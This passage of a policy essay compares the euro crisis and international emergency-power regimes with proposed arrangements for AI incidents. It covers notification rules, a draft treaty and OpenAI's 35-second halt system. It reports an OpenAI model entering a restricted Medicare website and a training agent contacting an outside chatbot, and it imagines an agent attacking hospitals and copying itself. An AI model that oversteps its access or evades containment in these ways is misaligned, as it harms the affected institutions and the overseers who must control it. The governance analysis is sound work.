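Opponents challenged several of these measures, but no court blocked any of them. Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, argued that the permanent fund broke the no-bail-out rule. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in November 2012, seven weeks after the fund opened. The judges reasoned that a state receiving a loan must repay it as well as its existing debts, and that strict conditions preserve the state's incentive to manage its budget carefully.

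Peter Gauweiler, a Bavarian politician, and others challenged the 2012 bond programme before Germany's Constitutional Court, which doubted its legality and, for the first time in its history, referred a question to the Court of Justice. The European judges approved the programme in June 2015, classing it as monetary policy because its purpose was to make the Bank's interest rates effective throughout the euro area. They also relied on safeguards that prevented investors from counting on the Bank to buy their bonds. The Bank had to wait some time after a government issued a bond before buying it, and could not announce beforehand which bonds it would buy. The German court accepted the ruling a year later.

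The two courts clashed over the much larger purchases that the Bank had begun in 2015 to raise inflation, by then worth more than 2 trillion euros. The Court of Justice had approved them in 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German judges called that ruling incomprehensible and said it exceeded the European court's powers, because that court had not seriously weighed the benefits of the purchases against side effects such as losses for savers. They gave the Bank three months to show that it had weighed these effects, or the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part. The Bank supplied documents, the German government and parliament said in July that they were satisfied, and the purchases continued.

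The German ruling showed that a national court could threaten a common programme years after its launch. But blocking a programme after the event is far more disruptive than forbidding it when the rules are drafted. By 2015 the 2012 programme had supported bond markets for almost three years, and a judgment against it could have restarted the panic. The courts had little practical freedom to reject it, but they added conditions that shaped later programmes.

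### The "failing forward" argument

Jones, who had explained the crisis by capital flight, went on to study this run of partial repairs with two other political scientists. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016), in *Failing Forward?*, argue that it follows a regular cycle:

1. Governments want different things, so they can agree only on what the most reluctant of them will accept.
2. The institutions they create are therefore incomplete.
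3. The missing parts help to cause a crisis.
4. Governments again settle for the least that all of them can accept. That contains the crisis and gives the common institutions somewhat more authority.
5. The institutions are still incomplete, so the cycle starts again, and over time the small steps add up to much deeper integration.

The argument combines two theories that scholars usually treat as rivals. Liberal intergovernmentalism explains the bargains as the result of states pursuing their own interests. Neofunctionalism explains why pressure for further integration builds between bargains. Common institutions create problems that only further integration seems to solve, and officials in those institutions push for it.

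Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) clarify their argument in a second article with the main title *Failing forward?*, and give two examples of failure. In December 2011 the Bank offered long-term loans to commercial banks, which appeared to calm the markets for Spanish and Italian debt. But the loans also tied banks and governments more closely together, and the crisis returned the next summer. In the second example, the common supervisor was supposed to let the rescue fund put capital directly into weak banks. Governments withdrew that option when Cyprus's banks got into trouble in 2013, and the fund never used it.

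Jones and colleagues expect the cycle under three conditions. First, the crisis must hit many members, be unfamiliar and seem to threaten the system's survival. Second, European institutions must already have some, but not all, authority in the field. Third, the existing arrangement must be hard to undo, as the euro was. Being able to suspend a rule makes undoing it less hard. Cyprus and Greece, for example, temporarily restricted the movement of money because that was easier than leaving the currency. Jones and colleagues deny that every crisis deepens integration or that deeper integration is always good.

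Jones and colleagues summarise objections from other scholars who tested the argument in the same journal issue. Martin Rhodes thinks that leaders went well beyond the minimum they could all accept in the pandemic. David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia reply that the joint borrowing was too small to steer the economy, was officially temporary and did not address the imbalances within the euro area. Shawn Donnelly stresses the power of the strongest members, which go outside the EU's institutions when they cannot get their way inside them, as they did with the permanent rescue fund. Two other objections concern setbacks to integration. Lisa Conant argues that incomplete rights for EU citizens contributed to Britain's departure, partly because millions of the people most affected could not vote in the 2016 referendum. Emmons and Pavone show that governments and EU officials found arguments for doing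 little while Hungary and Poland weakened their courts.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "incomplete". Jones and colleagues concede that there may be no objective standard for a complete institution, so they rely on what decision-makers come to believe is missing. Almost any institution looks incomplete after a crisis, so the argument explains past reforms better than it predicts which crises will lead to reform. The condition about the expense of going back is more useful for prediction, because that expense can be estimated beforehand.

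### What improvisation cost

More than two years passed between the first Greek loans and Draghi's speech. The IMF reviewed its part in the first Greek programme in 2013. The programme was based on a forecast that output in 2012 would be 5.5% lower than in 2009, but it was 17% lower. Unemployment reached 25% instead of the expected 15%. The IMF concluded that Greece's private creditors should have taken losses earlier. These creditors gave up more than half of the face value of about 200 billion euros of bonds in March 2012, and by then some had sold their bonds or been repaid in full with money from the official loans.

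Some of this loss would have occurred even without delay. Greece's deficit in 2009 was about 15% of output, and no arrangement would have let it borrow on that scale for long. But an agreed procedure for reducing a member's debt could have brought forward the decision on Greece, and earlier bond purchases on the 2012 terms would probably have spared Spain and Italy a year of very high interest rates.

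In *Politics of Last Resort* (2019), Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, argues that Europe's leaders came to govern by emergency. They presented unusual measures as the only possible answer to an urgent threat, decided them in informal meetings and kept many of them afterwards. White argues that voters could not hold anyone in particular responsible, because authority was spread among finance ministers, central bankers and IMF officials.

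Two letters support the charge. In November 2010 Jean-Claude Trichet, then the Bank's president, wrote to Ireland's finance minister that the Bank would allow further emergency loans to Irish banks only if the government asked for a rescue. Ireland asked two days later. The Bank published the letter only in 2014. In August 2011 Trichet and Draghi, who then headed Italy's central bank, sent Silvio Berlusconi's government a confidential list of reforms to public spending, wages and pensions, though no treaty gave the Bank a say over Italian pensions. The Bank started buying Italian bonds within days.

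Defenders of the improvisation compare it with the alternatives. Luuk van Middelaar, a Dutch historian who advised the president of the European Council during the crisis, argues in *Alarums and Excursions* (2019) that a union built to make rules had to learn to respond to events that rule-makers cannot foresee. The legal scholar Bruno de Witte concluded in 2015 that the crisis measures had made the Union's institutions more varied without changing its constitution. National parliaments approved the permanent fund, and Germany's parliament voted on the fund's loans. Five more countries have joined the euro since the crisis began. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that support for the EU and the euro recovered after the crises, which partly contradicts their 2016 warning that constant crisis would wear that support down.

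Defenders of the flexible reading of the treaties are right that it saved the euro, since a treaty revision could not have been ready in July 2012. Their case is weaker on the terms under which the euro survived. The parliaments of the lending countries had a real vote on the loans, while the Greek voters who rejected the creditors' terms in 2015 received harsher ones.

### Means and will

In 2010 and 2012, euro area policymakers improvised against the same panic with different means. The permanent fund had 500 billion euros, while Italy's public debt was about 2 trillion and Spain's almost 900 billion. If a fund can buy only some of a country's bonds, bondholders have reason to sell before its money runs out, so the fund can hasten the run it is meant to stop. The central bank cannot run out of euros because it creates them. Its limits were law, politics and the risk of inflation, which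 was low in a slump.

The Bank had the means in 2010 too, so the means alone were not enough. In 2012 Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly supported Draghi, although Jens Weidmann, the new head of the Bundesbank, voted against the programme. Weidmann could not block it, because the 1992 treaty had made the Bank independent of governments and its council could decide by a simple majority. The most successful improvisation of the crisis therefore depended on rules that the founders had written for ordinary times. If the council had needed unanimity, as the finance ministers often do, the promise would probably have failed in the first vote.

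### Who improvises in AI

AI governance has no treaty to reinterpret and no central bank, so whoever is closest to the problem improvises. The clearest case so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report (VandeHei, 2026), it began in private talks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials that their AI was progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The officials worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and for the government's AI testing centre.

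The NSA asked the companies to pause this research. Google all but stopped in November, and Anthropic had been holding back since October, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds*, a report by Matishak and Martin (2026) for the news site The Record. The NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The discoveries were separate from the papers Anthropic had published two days earlier on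 the mathematics behind the new methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government, which they consulted closely on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by the middle of 2027.

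Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering rules for the companies. They would require security clearances for people doing sensitive work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and reduce commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The agency also conducts wider reviews of unreleased models, some of which the administration has rejected or pulled back. VandeHei likened these reviews to "a secret regulatory regime".

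There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Publishing a method of attack would help criminals and spies before banks and governments could replace their systems, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such findings and when. The arrangement also produced a warning before any attack became public, which is a better start than the euro area made in 2010.

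In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian points out that neither the companies nor the civilian agency responsible for encryption standards had named the affected algorithms. As he understood it, experts who had been briefed were sworn to secrecy. Outsiders had to piece the story together from hints, and a panicked switch to new encryption could cost more and cause more outages than a planned one. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak.

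The pause fits the definition of improvisation well because it rested on requests, and no published rule set out when the NSA could make one, how long a pause could last or who could review it. Pringle could at least challenge a treaty in court, and Gauweiler an announced programme. An outsider has very little to challenge when a company accepts a request in private.

The European Central Bank's council also included the head of every euro country's national central bank, whereas one government handled the cryptography findings for everyone who relies on the same algorithms. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. No report describes an international procedure for telling other countries, or mentions the US government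 using the AI-incident channel it had agreed with China in September.

The NSA's influence also extends only as far as American jurisdiction and goodwill. It could persuade three companies, all based in the United States, but it has no equivalent of the central bank's unlimited supply of euros. If a laboratory in China or elsewhere found the same weaknesses, an American request would not stop its work. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

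The example agreement would not have changed much. The discovery came from testing finished models, which no article covers, so the United States would have had no duty to tell the other 41 parties.

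## Emergency powers written in advance

States can agree before a crisis on who must warn whom. They can also give a body emergency powers in advance, allowing it to act outside its ordinary procedure once a stated event occurs. Unlike an escape clause, which helps one party, an emergency power lets the body act for all parties, for example by issuing a warning, releasing a reserve or ordering a shutdown.

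Drafters have to decide what triggers the power, who declares that the trigger has occurred, what the body may then do, for how long, and who reviews its conduct. The Roman Republic had rules for most of these. In a crisis, usually a war, the Senate advised a consul to appoint a dictator, who commanded the state for at most six months. The official who declared the emergency normally gave the power to someone else. This arrangement worked for about three centuries, until Sulla and Caesar took the office without the time limit.

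### The World Health Organization in January 2020

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government has 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO's Director-General then consults a committee of outside experts and may declare a public health emergency of international concern. The declaration allows the Director-General to issue non-binding recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed.

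The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus. Its members split about evenly, and it advised waiting. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, declared the emergency on 30 January, when countries outside China had reported fewer than 100 cases. An independent panel later concluded that he could have declared it by 22 January.

That delay probably mattered less than how governments responded in the weeks that followed. Most did little in February, and many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the regulations at the time. Dozens had already imposed travel bans against his advice. The emergency lasted until May 2023.

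Amended regulations took effect in September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which gives a legal definition to the word governments responded to in 2020. The Director-General can still only make recommendations. The amendments do not bind states that rejected them in time. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

### The oil-sharing trigger

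The International Energy Agency has the opposite design, with a numerical trigger and binding measures. Oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, after an Arab oil embargo. When its staff find that supplies to the group have fallen or will probably fall by 7%, each member must cut its consumption by 7%, and the members share the available oil. A committee has 48 hours to check the data and another 48 to report, and the governing board then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to decide. The measures go ahead within 15 days unless a large majority votes to stop them, so one government cannot block them.

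The agency has never applied this trigger. In 1979 the Iranian revolution cut supplies by only about 4%, but prices more than doubled as governments and companies rushed to build up stocks. The trigger measured lost supply, but most of the damage came from this panic buying. Sweden asked for help under a separate rule for single countries, and the agency did not activate that rule either.

In 1984 members agreed on a looser procedure that lets them consult at any time and release reserves together, whatever the size of the shortage. They used it in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022. The 2005 release came four days after Hurricane Katrina struck the American oil industry. In March 2026 they agreed to release 400 million barrels, the most ever, eleven days after the start of the war with Iran. They again chose the looser procedure, although the war had disrupted tanker traffic through the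 Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

The looser procedure works because another binding rule requires members to hold reserves equal to 90 days of imports. When a shock came, governments had to agree only on how much to release. An AI agreement could likewise bind its parties to prepare, for example by keeping staff on call and equipment ready, and leave more of the decision until a shock occurs.

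### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, hours after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms. Five months later, states adopted two conventions, one of which requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The notice must include the accident's time, place and likely cause, and the weather. Each party must name a contact point, and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its own open around the clock.

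The second convention lets a country ask for specialists and equipment, and requires the others to say promptly whether they can provide them. The requesting country keeps control of the work on its own territory. Brazil asked for such help in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and four people died.

Neither convention penalises a country for staying silent. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility. Europe at least knew from the monitoring stations that there had been a release. A hospital whose computers fail may not know that an AI agent caused the failure, let alone whose agent it was, so silence would do more harm after an AI incident than after a nuclear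 accident.

### When emergency powers last

The WHO's present powers began as an improvisation during the SARS outbreak of 2003, when it warned travellers to avoid affected places. It did so without the consent of those places' governments, and no rule allowed this. Two years later governments wrote similar powers into the health regulations. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen calls this a ratchet effect. When critics instead reverse or contain the new powers, he calls it a rollback.

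He compares six cases from the WHO, the European Union and the United Nations Security Council. The cases fit best with the explanation that emergency powers last when their defenders can persuade others that the powers were proportionate to the danger. They fit less well with the explanations that powerful states get the outcome they want or that the organisation's formal rules decide it. SARS killed fewer than 800 people before the outbreak ended, and the WHO could claim some of the credit for containing it. In 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of swine flu that turned out to be mild. It had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, and critics found that some of its advisers had ties to vaccine makers. It later published the names of its committee members and loosened the link between its alerts and national plans.

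The Security Council took longer to scale back its powers. After September 2001 it froze the assets of suspected terrorists without a hearing. In 2008 Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, won a ruling at the EU's Court of Justice against the European law that applied the freeze to him. The Council then created an ombudsperson to hear complaints. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name from the sanctions list, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless all members of the sanctions committee oppose it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

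If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, an expiry date will not be enough, because an organisation that wins the argument for keeping an emergency power can have it renewed. The European Central Bank's crisis bond purchases became an accepted tool in this way, with the approval of the EU's Court of Justice. Safeguards should therefore help critics challenge the organisation's case. The body should publish its reasons and the names of its advisers, and the people it affects should have somewhere to complain. In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman also proposed that each renewal of a national emergency should need a larger majority than the one before, rising to 80%, so that a minority could eventually end the emergency.

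### The US-China incident channel

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is still largely undefined. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security during the preparatory talks. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

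In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover, or what either side must do after an alert. China's public summary of the dialogue omitted several items on the American agenda.

The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not settle these points in public. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In AsiaOne's report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the meeting did not mention the channel. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

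During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow agreed more specific rules about when each side had to act and what it had to do. They set up a hotline in 1963, with operators on duty at all hours. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless.

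A crisis hotline doesn't help if nobody answers it. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries now have a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

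In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test into an American power company's network, Beijing would have to tell Washington within hours, possibly before it understood what had happened, and Washington might treat the message as a confession. A rule that an alert is not an admission of fault would help, as would agreed wording for "we do not know yet". In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Exchanging alerts requires much less of rivals than acting together.

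### The Medicare breach and a duty to notify

An AI incident can stay hidden for months when nobody has to report it, as happened in Australia. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days later (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the incident (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Officials' emails and texts show delays in Canberra as well (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

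If a 24-hour reporting rule had applied and OpenAI had noticed the breach at once, Services Australia could have known by 19 June. It could have closed the gap, kept the computer logs and checked its other sites for the same weakness, while officials elsewhere looked for similar visits. The rule would not have prevented the breach, or had any effect until OpenAI discovered what its model had done. A duty to report therefore also needs a duty to monitor, because otherwise a company gains by not looking.

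California already requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But these reports go to the company's own regulators, and neither set of rules requires a company to tell a foreign government that its model has entered that government's systems.

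In November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The government also plans a regulator, security duties for developers of frontier models and outside evaluation of those models (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, 2026), and has promised "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). An Australian law can bind a company that does business in Australia, but it could do much less about a developer with no customers or offices there, so a treaty would help.

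The Medicare case also shows why the threshold for notifying should be low. Reading a few statistics would hardly count as a threat to national security, so the alerts that Washington proposed to Beijing would probably not have covered it. Under a test modelled on the health regulations, the incident would have qualified because the behaviour was unexpected and crossed a border, and nobody would have needed to decide whether it was serious. A shutdown order needs a higher threshold because it is far more disruptive than a notification.

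### The MIRI draft's timetable and protective actions

Scher and colleagues wrote deadlines into their draft treaty. A party that suspects a violation notifies the other government, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, their template, allows ten days for clarification, and they suggest that even five may be too many. If the complaining party is not satisfied, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, though someone could still send a model out over a network. The Council must approve inspections by consensus, so the United States and China can each block one on their own territory.

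Article XII goes much further. If there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of its rules, a party may take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, milder steps such as sanctions must come first. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

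Most treaties leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues defend stating them openly. Their draft depends on deterrence, which works better when governments know beforehand what would provoke an attack. A state that believed its survival was at risk would probably act whatever the treaty said, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If states might use force anyway, written limits give other governments a standard for judging it.

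That defence is weaker for the trigger than for the limits, because the state that wants to strike also decides whether its evidence is credible. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly on evidence of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that one of 50 suspicious data centres is secretly training a banned model, and that analysts catch a guilty site 90% of the time but wrongly flag 5% of innocent ones. On average they flag 0.9 guilty sites and 2.45 innocent ones, so only about 27% of their alarms are correct. If an independent inspection with the same accuracy confirms an alarm, the figure rises to 87%. The emergency exception lets a state skip this inspection, the step that does most to prevent a mistaken attack.

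The review does not make up for this, because it comes after the bombing and either Council member could block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate binds only parties to the treaty, so an outside state could still retaliate. The draft's appeal to self-defence is also contested, since the United Nations Charter mentions that right "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments reject strikes against a distant danger. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

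Force can also fail to achieve its aim. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret weapons programme. The 2025 strikes on Iran, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, did not end the conflict, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran eight months later. If the suspected data centre were in a country with nuclear weapons, an attack meant to prevent one catastrophe could cause another.

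### Stopping a model in seconds

Companies now hold the fastest emergency power over AI. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system that tracks every research job running its models and can stop the jobs' output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Output also stops if the system fails. The company presents the system as one of several layers of protection in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. By comparison, the MIRI draft allows five days for a clarification.

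The 35 seconds begin only when somebody has decided to stop the job. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. At the new speed, the technical part of the halt would have taken less than half a percent of that delay, so most of the time to be saved is in the human decision.

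OpenAI decides when to use this switch, and no government can use it directly. It covers the company's research computers, not the products that customers use. But it weakens one argument against giving an international body the power to halt AI systems, which is that a halt order could not take effect in time.

### Shock C under each design

In shock C, a company's agent attacks hospitals and payment networks in six countries overnight and copies itself onto their machines. The existing designs would handle it very differently.

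| Design | Time to the first step | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-style declaration | Days, while experts meet | Recommendations that the host state may ignore |
| Oil-style trigger | Up to eight days, then up to 15 more | Binding measures, if the damage reaches the set figure |
| Nuclear-style notification | Immediate, once the host state knows | The six countries learn the source, but nobody has to stop it |
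| US-China channel | Not specified | The two governments can talk, while the others have no line |
| MIRI dispute procedure | 36 hours, then up to five days | An explanation, followed by measures that both powers must approve |
| MIRI protective actions | Immediate | None, because the company trained the agent lawfully |
| Company halt system | 35 seconds after the company decides | Output stops on the company's own computers |

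None of these would reliably stop the agent by morning, but their better parts could be combined. A seventh article in the example agreement could first require each party to tell any country whose systems its AI has entered without permission, within 24 hours of finding out. Before a system could be halted, three parties would have to report serious harm to an essential service, and an officer of the technical body, on duty at all hours, would have to find that the same AI system probably caused it. The officer could then require the host state to have only that system stopped. For example, three governments might report by four in the morning and the officer might decide by five. If the host state passed on the order within the hour, and the company could act as fast as OpenAI says it can, the agent's own servers would stop at about six.

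The halt would lapse after three days. A majority of the 42 parties (22 votes) could extend it by two weeks. Further extensions would need 26, 30 and then 34 votes, following Ackerman's rising scale. An independent reviewer would publish the evidence within a month.

Rivals might invent reports to shut down a competitor. Requiring three reports and the officer's finding makes that harder, and the agreement can tolerate some errors because a halt, unlike an air strike, is easy to undo. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was 13 billion dollars, or about 107 million dollars every three days. The billion-dollar chip levy described earlier could cover the revenue lost in nine wrongful three-day halts of its entire business in a year.

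Governments may still refuse. Kratsios's remark suggests that the present American administration would reject any foreign official with a say over an American company. In a weaker version, each state would appoint its own officer, who could halt a system at another state's request and would have to answer within an hour. The host state would still make the decision, so this version would fail if that state refused to believe the others, although its refusal would be on record.

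Under either version, the agent's copies in the six countries would keep running after the company's servers stopped, and each country would have to find and remove them itself. The company knows best what the copies look like and which machines they contacted, so the notice should have to include those details, as notice of a nuclear accident must include weather conditions.

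## Whether the euro's lessons carry over to AI, and whether they can be applied before a crisis

Governments would have to accept an officer with the power to halt an AI system before any agent had attacked a hospital. The euro's history suggests that they should, because its members paid heavily for settling such questions in the middle of a crisis. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI agreement will be incomplete in the way the euro was.
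2. The shocks it meets will be comparable to those that hit the euro.
3. Governments can agree beforehand on mechanisms for adjustment, exit and emergency action.
4. They will use those mechanisms when a shock comes.

The safest claim is that an AI agreement, like the euro's, would be incomplete. The euro's founders knowingly left out a common budget, and governments are already leaving similar gaps with AI. The US and China have a channel for AI incidents but no public definition of an incident, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence. An AI agreement would also have more gaps that nobody can foresee than the euro did. Europe's finance ministers could learn from centuries of bank runs, but no government has dealt with an AI agent that copies itself through hospitals in several countries.

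### How alike the shocks are

The euro crisis was slow compared with some AI shocks. About half a year passed between the Greek government's announcement of its true deficit and the first rescue loans, and markets closed at weekends, which gave ministers two days at a time to act. In shock C, the agent does its damage in one night. Shock A is slower than the euro crisis, because better algorithms make the training cap less effective over years.

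Most emergency measures in the euro crisis were also reversible. Greece closed its banks and reopened them three weeks later, and a central bank can sell the bonds it has bought. Governments can lift a halt to an AI system just as easily. But nobody can recall a model once copies are on the internet, so waiting too long does more lasting harm than acting too soon.

The euro had 16 members in early 2010, whereas in AI, Scher and colleagues consider only the participation of the United States and China essential. Two governments can reach a deal faster than sixteen, but neither can outvote the other the way the European Central Bank's council outvoted the Bundesbank in 2012.

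Bond yields gave the euro area a public measure of trouble. They gave little warning before the crisis, but a government that could no longer borrow had to act. No comparable market price exists for the risks of AI, and shares in an AI company may even rise on news that its models can do something dangerous. If the law made developers insure themselves against harm abroad, the premiums might serve as a rough substitute, but insurers have almost no record of losses to base them on.

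AI also has no institution with unlimited means to contain a crisis, as the euro had in its central bank. A company can stop its own servers and a government can stop the companies on its territory, but neither can promise to contain a model that someone else holds.

When the crisis came, the euro's members were already tied together by a single market, a court and a shared currency that was very hard to leave. They repaired the euro's rules because the alternative was worse for everyone. Jones and colleagues expect a crisis to deepen integration only if common institutions already have some authority and the existing arrangement is hard to undo. An AI agreement would meet neither condition in its early years, and two AI powers that kept their chips on their own territory could go back to racing.

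The two kinds of shock are therefore only partly comparable. Both expose a gap in the agreement and hit some members harder than others. The differences mostly make improvisation less promising for AI, which strengthens the case for preparing. But they also make preparation harder, because drafters have no price to watch and must base triggers on tests and incident reports that governments will dispute.

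### Rival models

Researchers more often compare AI with other fields than with the euro. *International AI Institutions*, by the legal research institute LawAI, sorts the proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Four comparisons are relevant to how an agreement should handle shocks.

| | AI | Euro | Nuclear non-proliferation | Financial standards | Disease control | Defensive alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
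| Speed of shocks | Hours to years | Days to years | Years | Days to years | Days to weeks | Days to months |
| Can states undo the harm? | Often not | Largely | Seldom | Largely | No | No |
| Decisive parties | Two states, a few companies | A few large members and the central bank | The nuclear powers | The main financial centres | Whichever state has the outbreak | Two or three powers |
| Public signal | None | Bond yields | Inspections, detected tests | Market prices | Case counts, often late | The enemy's attack |
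| Unlimited rescuer | None | Central bank | None | Central banks | None | None |
| Existing integration | Shallow | Very deep | Moderate | Deep | Moderate | Shallow |

On these features, AI has more in common with non-proliferation than with the euro. Both involve a few decisive powers, harm that is hard to undo and a physical bottleneck (enriched uranium or advanced chips). The comparison is strongest for shock B, in which an outsider acquires the means to train at the cap, and weaker for finished models. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, points out that states ran nuclear programmes in identifiable places and that others could verify their tests, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. Models also spread across borders. According to Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Chinese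 models went from a small minority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in February 2026 to a majority in September.

Wagman prefers the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and whose risk group Wagman once chaired. Its members agree on norms, experts review each country, and countries that fall short find it harder to do business abroad. The standards specify results rather than technical methods, which would soon be obsolete. That suits shock A, and the FATF has a good record of keeping up. In 2019, without negotiating a treaty, it extended its rules to companies dealing in cryptocurrency, and more than 120 countries have adopted that framework. However, its penalties work because outsiders need access to the largest financial centres. In AI, the countries that most need restraining control the market themselves, so they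 would have to shut themselves out of it.

Yang takes disease control as a model, which fits shock C because outbreaks and escaped agents both cross borders quickly and from an uncertain source. A government might hide either one to avoid embarrassment. But it might also hide an AI incident to protect a capability it wants to keep, while no government hopes to gain from an epidemic on its own territory.

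MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the institute's draft treaty with alliances between enemies, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany, or China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The non-proliferation treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, but the draft would stop everyone, including the superpowers. The comparison explains why rivals might sign and accept large sacrifices. The essay concedes that the threat from AI may not look clear, external or defeatable, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The 1941 alliance also points to a problem of timing, because Churchill and Stalin became allies only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union.

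The euro is useful to designers of an AI agreement as an unusually well-documented case of states discovering under pressure that their agreement lacked a necessary part, and it shows which decision rules let them act. It is a poor guide to what an AI agreement should forbid or inspect.

### The case for agreeing early

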